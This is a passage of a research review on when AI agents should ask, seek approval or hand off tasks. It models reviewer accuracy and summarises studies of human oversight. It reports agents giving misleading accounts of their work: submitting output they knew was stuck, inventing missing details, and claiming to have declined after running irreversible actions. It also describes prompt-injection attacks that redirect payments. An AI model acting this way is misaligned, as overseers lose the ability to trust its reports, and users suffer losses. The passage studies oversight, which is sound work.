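On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task helped a great deal, but by 70% it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. This may be because an agent can rewrite code it got wrong. It may also be because a fully informed agent needed only one action for some of these tasks, which made all five timings the same. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences could be due to chance.

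A refund agent can't easily take back money it has sent, so it is probably closer to the MCP-Atlas case. In the coat exchange, asking had a greater downside after the agent cancelled the first order. If the agent's question is which coat the customer wants, the answer also becomes less useful at that point, which is a second reason to ask early.

But an agent that asks before doing anything may not know what to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with information missing. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

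### Whether agents ask

HiL-Bench measures whether agents notice such gaps on their own. It has 300 tasks, half on code repair and half on writing database queries. People removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, creating 1,131 gaps in total. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A language model plays the human and answers only questions that address one of the gaps. An agent's score combines the share of gaps it asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant, so asking about everything lowers the score.

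| | All information given | Agent has to ask | Share of gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Database queries, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Code repair, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Code repair, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The first two columns give the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table, but the gap is large either way. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may now be smaller.

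Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop to poor judgement about when to ask. The scoring makes the drop steeper because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of closing each of 3.8 gaps, the average number, would close them all in about 15% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, so a model that misses two gaps in five can fail most tasks.

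In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. When they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it became better at asking questions and finishing tasks. Training it on either database queries or code repair also improved its questions in the other, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

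The literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two other benchmarks with similar results. In one, agents tended to make up missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. In the other, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested whether agents respond to how burdensome it is to ask. They built 285 tasks with missing information, and Gulati and colleagues drew theirs from a subset of these. In one experiment, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks and changed only how the prompt described the user. Without asking questions, the model met an average of 39.3% of the tasks' intermediate goals.

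| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

With the very busy user, each question gained about 0.13 points. When the user was waiting, the agent asked 142 more questions, which gained only about 0.06 points each, so it seems to have dropped the less useful questions first when the user was very busy. However, the descriptions also told the agent when to ask, and none of them stated a penalty for asking, so it may have been following instructions rather than weighing the benefit of a question against a penalty.

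Asking more often did not reliably lead to more success. In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues, with 100 sessions for each model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through the task on average. In the MCP-Atlas runs, learning the goal had lost most of its value by that point. The models also differ in other ways, so the test can't show whether better questions explain the difference in success.

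### A question that hides an approval request

When LookOut asked whether to create an appointment, the user could say "yes" or "do it". Either reply told the program what the user wanted and authorized it to act. Horvitz's patent on the method, filed in 1999, calls this a suggested action with user approval. Combining clarification and approval did no harm because the calendar belonged to the user, who had both the information and the authority.

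In a shop, the customer can clarify a request, but staff have the authority to approve it. If the agent asks the customer, "Shall I refund the kettle to your card?", a yes settles which order the customer meant. It is almost no evidence that the shop owes the refund, since a customer who isn't entitled to it will probably say yes too. If the software records the yes as an approval, nobody checks the policy. In the earlier example, that leaves an expected loss of 20, and the refund appears in the log as approved by a person.

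The same confusion can arise on a user's own computer. Anthropic's agent software sends permission requests and clarifying questions to the same function in the developer's application, which has to check the tool's name to tell them apart. Suppose a coding agent asks whether to delete the old backups or the log files, and the user picks the log files. The deletion is a separate tool call with its own permission check. But according to Anthropic, a rule that allows a tool can let the call through before the application asks the user. A user who had set such a rule for deletions would see only the question, which didn't include an option to delete nothing.

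A developer can detect a hidden approval request by checking what the agent does after each possible reply. If a reply leads straight to an action, the message should describe that action in full, make it easy to refuse, and go to someone with the authority to approve it. In the refund example, the agent would ask the customer which order they meant and then send the proposed refund to a reviewer, at a total cost of 7.

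### Handing over a half-finished task

A full handoff makes sense when the agent would otherwise face many more decisions that it can't make well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a task outside the agent's defined scope as one reason to escalate. Agents may rarely choose a full handoff. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models play a maze game with a person, in which either player could reach the target. On each turn, the model moved its own piece, told the person which way to move, or let the person decide.

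The three models that could solve the mazes alone involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves when the person was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. On first moves, no model let the person decide. That was reasonable in this game, because the model saw the whole maze and the person saw only part of it, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would hand a task over to someone who knew more than it did. The people were also four of the paper's authors.

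When an agent hands off partway through a task, the employee also needs to know what has already been done. In the coat exchange, the agent has already cancelled the original order and reserved the larger coat when it gets stuck on refunding the price difference. An employee who starts again from the customer's first message might refund the full price of the original coat or reserve the larger coat again. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say a handoff must preserve the choices already accepted, the effects that have already happened, and the obligations still open. Here, the customer has agreed to a cheaper coat, the original order has been cancelled, and the shop owes the difference.

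One method for handing a task from one model to another lists the remaining obligations before the second model proposes anything. It runs a proposal only if it covers all of them, and it counts an obligation as met only when the environment confirms it. For example, a refund would count only once the payment system showed it, even if the first agent's notes already said it was done. The method was about as accurate as strong agents that did the whole task themselves, at 22.0% to 34.6% of their cost.

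*Handoff Debt* (2026) defines handoff debt as the extra effort a successor spends because the handoff left something out. The effect of missing information can be large. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), GPT-5.4 finished 52.1% of 739 interrupted tasks when it received a structured summary of their state, and 85.3% when it also had information about the target state, which a real successor wouldn't have. A summary that suits one successor may not suit another, and its effect can also depend on the task. Structured summaries raised one model's scores by 6 points on tasks that depended on earlier conversation, but lowered them by 9 points on tasks that depended on the state of tools. All of these experiments used agents as successors, whereas a person would read a long log more slowly but could phone the customer.

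Learning to defer assigns the expert a fixed expected loss on each case, but the cost of a handoff depends on when it happens. A handoff costs 16 at the start of the exchange. After the cancellation it costs 55, including 30 for the delay and perhaps 10 for the employee to work out what the agent has done. Asking a reviewer to approve the price difference costs less, at 34, because the agent still knows where the task stands and needs only a decision. An agent that will probably have to hand over an exchange should do so before it cancels anything.

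## Setting the threshold from stakes, reviewer accuracy and delay

If the reviewer never errs, the agent should defer a refund when the chance that the refund is wrong exceeds 2.5%. Real reviewers block only a share $s$ of wrong actions (the catch rate) and also block a share $f$ of right ones (the false-refusal rate). Both rates change the threshold, and if the reviewer is poor enough, no refund is worth deferring.

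### The threshold for an approval request

Executing an action that has probability $q$ of being wrong has an expected loss of $qL$. If the agent asks for approval instead, the shop pays $c + d$ for the review and the delay. A wrong action gets past the reviewer with probability $1-s$, and the reviewer blocks a right one with probability $f$, so the total is

$$c + d + q(1-s)L + (1-q)fB.$$

This is less than $qL$ when

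$$q > \frac{c+d+fB}{sL+fB}.$$

With a perfect reviewer, $s=1$ and $f=0$, so the threshold reduces to $(c+d)/L$, which is Chow's rule. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong refunds and blocks 5% of the right ones, it is $6/101$, or 5.9%.

Many published thresholds leave out the reviewer's errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply Chow's rule to agents, and *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies it to support tickets. There, a misrouted ticket costs five times as much as having a person sort it, so the system routes a ticket itself when it is at least 80% confident. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right and calls the extension to imperfect ones straightforward. Including reviewer errors takes little algebra, but it can reverse the decision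 on many cases.

In a full handoff, the person makes the decision from scratch and is wrong with probability $h$. Under the learning-to-defer rule, the agent should defer when $(q-h)L > c+d$. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for checking figures that software has read from financial documents. The person's error rate in a handoff doesn't depend on the agent's, but in an approval request the reviewer misses a fixed share of the agent's errors. Suppose a handoff costs 16 and the employee is wrong 3% of the time, which brings the expected total cost to 22. An approval request to the reviewer who catches half of the errors costs $6 + 99q$, so the handoff is cheaper when $q$ is above 16%.

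### Acting, asking for review or doing nothing

The agent can also drop the action, which has an expected loss of $(1-q)B$ if dropping a wrong action costs nothing. Review beats doing nothing when

$$q < \frac{(1-f)B-c-d}{(1-s)L+(1-f)B}.$$

So review is the best option only between two thresholds. With the costs of the refund example ($L = 200$, $B = 20$, $c + d = 5$), these are:

| Catch rate $s$ | False-refusal rate $f$ | Execute the refund | Ask for review | Refuse the refund |
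|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $q$ below 2.5% | 2.5% to 75% | above 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | below 3.3% | 3.3% to 35.9% | above 35.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | below 5.9% | 5.9% to 11.8% | above 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | below 9.1% | never | above 9.1% |

For a refund with a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer in the last row, the expected loss is 20 if the agent executes the refund, 18 if it refuses and 22.9 if it asks for review. Review reduces the expected loss from a wrong refund by 3 but adds 5.9, including the loss from right refunds that the reviewer blocks. The shop is worse off on average than if the agent had paid without review, although the log shows that a person approved the refund.

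A reviewer is most useful when executing and refusing cost the same, which happens at $q = B/(L+B)$, or 9.1%. If review isn't the best option there, it isn't the best option anywhere. Comparing the costs at that point gives a minimum standard for the reviewer:

$$s - f > \frac{(c+d)(L+B)}{LB}.$$

In the refund example, the catch rate has to exceed the false-refusal rate by more than 27.5 percentage points. For a perfect reviewer, the condition reduces to Pietraszek's limit on the cost of a review, which is about 18.

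Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, between which the doctor should test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out the equations for an imperfect test, which have the same form as those for approval. The test's specificity corresponds to the catch rate, and one minus its sensitivity corresponds to the false-refusal rate.

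According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a final test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. The same applies to a reviewer. Without a review, the shop should refuse a refund that has a 12% chance of being wrong. Approval from the reviewer who catches 15% of errors lowers that chance only to 10.9%, so the shop should still refuse. Approval from the reviewer who catches half lowers it to 6.7%, which is low enough to pay the refund. But that review costs 5 and saves only 4.7 on average.

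A weak reviewer also limits how much a business can automate if it sets a reliability target instead of minimising cost. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of whether agents are reliable enough for business use, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to review.

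### How stakes and delay move the thresholds

Higher stakes lower the error probability at which an agent should defer to a reviewer. They also lower the probability at which it should do nothing, because each error the reviewer misses costs more. If a wrong account closure costs 2,000, leaving open an account that should be closed costs 20, and the reviewer catches half of the errors, review is the best option only when the probability that the closure is wrong is between 0.6% and 1.4%. At 5%, the expected loss is 100 for executing the closure, 56 for reviewing it, and 19 for leaving the account open. Higher stakes also do little to justify a weak reviewer, since the required gap between the catch rate and the false-refusal rate falls only from 27.5 to about 25 points.

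One kind of mistake can also be much worse than another within the same task. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. It sets the loss from a missed warm day at 100 times the loss from a review, and the loss from a false alarm at three times. With a perfect reviewer, the system should defer a prediction of "safe" if the chance of error is above 1%, but a prediction of "warm" only if that chance is above 33.3%.

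Their results also show how well a cautious default can do without a reviewer. The classifier's ordinary decisions led to a daily loss equivalent to about 2.6 reviews. Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer reduced this to 0.416, and adjusting the classifier's cut-off for the losses from each type of error, with no reviewer, reduced it to 0.596. With a simulated reviewer who was right 70% of the time, Yu and colleagues' method had a loss of 1.563, even though its rule allowed for the reviewer's errors. Using this reviewer was therefore better than having no safeguard but much worse than automatically favouring the safer decision. The loss values were illustrative, and the simulated reviewer was as likely to err on an easy day as on a hard one.

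A longer delay narrows the range in which review is worthwhile at both ends. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* charges a cost $w$ for each period that a task waits. If the person answers with probability $a$ in each period, the expected wait is $1/a$ periods, so the expected delay cost is $d = w/a$. If waiting costs the shop 0.25 an hour and the chance of an answer each hour is one in four, the expected delay cost is 1, as in the refund example. If the chance drops to one in forty at the weekend, the delay cost is 10. For the reviewer who catches 90% of errors, the range for review shrinks from 3.3–35.9% to 8.3–12.8%. With an expected wait of more than about 46 hours, review is never the best option. Delay also grows with the number of reviews already waiting, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models by charging for every query in the queue at each step.

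### Stating the losses as numbers

The thresholds are only as good as the values of $L$ and $B$. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies reviewers who tire, assigns a missed dangerous action 50 times the loss of a false alarm. At that ratio, escalating everything gave the lowest loss. The paper acknowledges that the ratio is a choice and that a less extreme one would change the result.

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty for missing a warm day from 1 to 500, counting each review as 1. At a penalty of 5, their deferral rule had a slightly higher daily loss than the classifier alone (0.275 compared with 0.268). At a penalty of 10, its loss was 19.2% lower. A manager therefore can't decide whether the reviewer is worth having without knowing whether a miss is as bad as five reviews or ten.

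*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends assigning monetary losses to errors only where evidence supports them. Otherwise, it suggests ranking errors by severity and setting a maximum rate for each critical kind, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding a limit.

An average loss can mislead even when each loss is known, because $L$ and $q$ may rise together. *The threshold model revisited* examines this dependence in medicine. Suppose half of the shop's refunds would each lose 20 if wrong and are wrong 1% of the time. The other half would each lose 380 and are wrong 9% of the time, because thieves prefer large refunds. The averages are 200 and 5%, which suggests an expected loss of 10 per refund, but the true figure is 17.2. The shop should use the amount of each refund as that refund's $L$.

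### Underestimating $q$ on rare, costly actions

The rule also assumes that $q$ is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates moves the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the resulting loss grows with the size of the bias. If an agent reports $q$ two percentage points too low and the threshold is 5.9%, it defers only when the true $q$ is above 7.9%.

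They also inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often each model escalated decisions such as loan approvals. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some online comments. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

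The damage is greatest when the agent underestimates $q$ on rare actions with high stakes. Suppose it proposes 990 refunds and 10 account closures, and the reviewer is perfect. The agent correctly reports a 2% chance of error on each refund, but it reports 0.2% on each closure when the true chance is 10%. Both reports are below their thresholds, so it executes everything. The refunds have an expected loss of 3,960 and the closures 2,000, whereas reviewing the closures would have cost 50. Closures make up 1% of the actions and a third of the loss. The average reported $q$ is 1.98% and the true average is 2.08%, so a calibration check on all 1,000 actions would not reveal the error.

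Such errors are likely because the agent has the fewest examples of the actions that need the lowest thresholds. Confirming an error rate that low takes over a thousand cases without an error, and more if the cases come in clusters, such as invoices from one supplier. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the classifier's risk of error from 1,195 past days. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869), but it had too little data to be accurate near the 1% threshold. It sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 a day, while Chow's rule sent 31% and cost 0.416.

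One safeguard is to distrust a low $q$ on unfamiliar cases. Yu and colleagues raised the estimated chance of error to at least 50% whenever a day looked unlike the training data. At ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day, so the system always asked for review. Always asking had the lowest loss at eight of those stations, provided the reviewer was perfect.

If the agent can also do nothing, the same safeguard makes it refuse every unfamiliar refund, because raising $q$ to 50% puts the refund above the 35.9% limit for review, even when the reviewer catches 90% of errors. A shop that wants a person to look at these cases has to require it separately, for example with the list of irreversible actions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage version in which software blocks forbidden actions,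 then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Neither depends on $q$, so an agent's overconfidence doesn't change how its actions are sorted.

For some actions, it isn't clear what $q$ should measure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because a long task often allows several good actions at each step, which makes the correctness of a single step ill-defined. Staff can check whether a refund is the right amount, but an edit to a program may have no single right answer to check against. Setting a threshold for such an edit would require an estimate of how much the edit lowers the chance of finishing the task, which a forecast of overall success doesn't provide.

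A developer also has to decide whether the model should apply the threshold itself. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, the models switched from escalating to acting at accuracies ranging from 53% to, in effect, over 100%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Training on worked calculations made the model almost perfect when it was given an accuracy, but when it wasn't, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary code can do this arithmetic without error, so a developer might as well compute the threshold outside the model and focus on estimating $q$.

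### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A reviewer who reads the same misleading records as the agent may miss the same errors, so a single catch rate may not apply to every wrong action. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all wrong refunds but only 30% of those to which the agent gave a $q$ of around 10%. At the average rate, review is the best option when $q$ is between 5.9% and 11.8%. At the 30% rate, the gap between $s$ and $f$ is 25 points, so review is never worthwhile. The shop therefore has to measure catch rates separately for different levels of $q$.

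Using another AI model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether coding attempts would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When a different prompt told the models to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. That is still poor, but a team could use the disagreements to decide which tasks to check more closely.

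Assuming fixed error rates can also make review look less useful than it is. Mungan notes in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests give a graded result, so doctors can vary the cut-off with the patient's initial risk. Assuming that the tests' accuracy is fixed leads to too little testing. A reviewer can likewise be stricter with a suspicious refund. Suppose the reviewer who normally catches half of the errors can catch 70% by blocking 20% of correct refunds. Using the stricter standard when $q$ is high widens the range of $q$ that warrants review from 5.9–11.8% to 5.9–14.5%.

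### What happens after a refusal

The formula assigns zero loss when a reviewer blocks a wrong action, but a customer who was owed a smaller refund then gets nothing. If that loss is set to 20, the same as for refusing a correct refund, the range for review by the reviewer who catches half of the errors moves only slightly, from 5.9–11.8% to 6.6–12.8%.

A second attempt by the agent matters more. Suppose the agent can reword a refused request and resubmit it to a second reviewer, who judges it independently. If each reviewer catches half of the wrong refunds, the two together block only 25% of them. They also block 0.25% of the right ones, so the gap between the two rates is under 25 points and review is no longer worthwhile, even before counting the second fee. The software should therefore link a resubmitted request to the original refusal.

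The agent may also claim to have refused when it didn't. *AgentAbstain* tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. It found cases where agents carried out an irreversible action and then said they had declined the task. Doing nothing costs $(1-q)B$ only if the action didn't happen, so the shop needs to check the record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's final message.

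### One risk budget or several

A shop that can't put a number on $L$ might limit the error rate instead, but a single limit counts a payment to the wrong account the same as an awkward sentence in an email. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the arguments of tool calls, which are details the model fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. It focuses on text planted by an attacker, perhaps in an email or on a webpage. Such text may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine which account receives a payment.

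Let $p_r$ be the share of all arguments that have role $r$, such as "target" (where an action goes) or "credential" (a password or key). An argument is violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes. If at most a share $\alpha$ of all arguments are both violated and allowed, the rate within role $r$ can still be as high as $\alpha/p_r$, because all of those arguments could have that role. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments, so an overall limit of 1% permits a rate of about 8% among targets. Guaranteeing 1% for targets would require an overall limit of about 0.12%.

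Rahman and colleagues instead use conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each role. They score each argument by its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. They tested this on recorded runs of six models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o and an overall limit of 10%, the violation rate among targets was 10.5% in one split of the data, although another table gives an average of 5.0% over 20 splits. Separate limits for each role allowed no violations among targets. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked target got through.

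The extra protection had a high cost. The figures below are averages over the six models.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if software rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One limit for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

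Most of the gain came from setting a separate threshold for each role. Rahman and colleagues reused thresholds unchanged on eight new combinations of attacks and models. Separate thresholds met a 2% limit every time, whether they were simple fixed thresholds or conformal ones, while a single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time.

Separate limits again require the most data for the rarest cases. A 1% conformal limit needs at least 99 checked examples, but the calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee covers only the pool. Attackers had also reached 85% to 94% of the targets, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Because the runs were recorded, the agent could not try another route after a block.

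A separate limit for each role determines which arguments to flag, but not what to do with them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that conformal risk control leaves out the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate. If software flags a payment because the account number may have come from an attacker's email, it is probably worth waiting for a reviewer who can phone the supplier. A reviewer who sees only the same email may approve the payment, so refusing it would be safer.

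## How well people judge the actions they are asked to approve

The worst of the hypothetical reviewers in the refund calculations caught 15% of wrong actions. Real people did slightly worse in a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead, and it lets safe ones run and blocks risky ones.

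Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a "clearly dangerous" command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

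Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in the post announcing it as the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who judged them dangerous. It also gives no false-refusal rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, but people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual.

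Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Catch rates for less obvious errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on subtler errors. Each participant used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks missed, in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read, test and edit the code before handing it in.

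Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They noticed another four but failed to fix them, so they might have caught 45% if they had only needed to reject bad code. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

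*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

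In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, or a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The third study compared the original trace with a version that had a specification linked to it.

| Study | What people judged | Wrong cases caught | Right cases refused |
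|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a silent defect | 39% fixed | not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Answers with a flowchart | 39% | 8% |
| | Answers with linked evidence | 52% | 17% |
| | Answers with a specification | 65% | 0% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers with the original trace | 54% | 8% |
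| | Answers with the trace and a specification | 54% | 0% |

The false-refusal rates are rough because each one rests on 12 judgements in the second study and 24 in the third. Participants in the second study could also answer that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

The catch rates in the third study follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the original trace to 77% with the specification, but participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose only because participants who saw the specification accepted two correct answers that people rejected with the original trace.

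In the refund example, review is worthwhile only if the catch rate exceeds the false-refusal rate by more than 27.5 percentage points. The participants in the third study would meet that standard, but Anthropic's testers would not, even if they never refused a safe command. However, answering a permission prompt takes only seconds. If a review cost 0.5 instead of 5, the required gap would be only 2.75 points, so a weak reviewer can still be worth consulting if each review costs little enough.

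### Why people approve wrong actions

In the third study, half of the answers were wrong, and judging them was the participants' only task. In ordinary use, wrong actions are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed actions is wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those and refuses 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer refuses 5 wrong ones and about 50 correct ones. About ten of every eleven refusals therefore stop a correct action, and a reviewer who notices this has a reason to refuse less often.

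Rare errors also make approval rates hard to interpret. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use and takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but careful reviewers could also approve that many. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or perhaps only because they disagree with them more often. Measuring the share of bad actions that users catch requires cases where the right answer is known, such as the commands planted in Anthropic's trial.

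A reviewer may also read a prompt carefully and still not know what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). We can't use the reports to estimate how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because people rarely report harm they prevented. The reports do show why prompts can be hard to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

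The same problem can arise with a refund. A prompt might accurately show an order number, an amount and a payment method code, but the reviewer needs to know that the money would go to a card that didn't pay for the order.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside and lists their actual effects for the user to accept or discard. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent judged the changes consistent with the task, so they stayed on the list for the user to reject. Once an agent has read a password, discarding its changes can't undo that, so YoloFS asks for permission before that kind of access.

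An action can also look right because the reasoning behind it sounds sensible. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why participants caught the smallest share of wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most. However, each display was used for a different set of tasks, which could also explain the result. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket held only two.

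Developers use similar shortcuts with code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the interviewers' own company. Some of the 17 treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases with silent defects, but in 23 of these they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect by showing a nonzero balance. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

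Reviewers also lack context when they have been doing something else. Eight of the twelve participants in the first browser study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one after a prompt from the agent and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Similarly, a shop's reviewer might approve the right amount for an order that the agent had wrongly selected ten turns earlier.

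Whether it is safe to upload code depends on whether the destination is public, so both a person and an automated reviewer need to know this before approving an upload. Anthropic gave its classifier this information, among other details. After these changes, the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

People pay less attention to prompts they have seen many times. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

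Practitioners report the same tendency. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. Respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest, because people tend to overstate their diligence. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

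Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that a visible mistake restores attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

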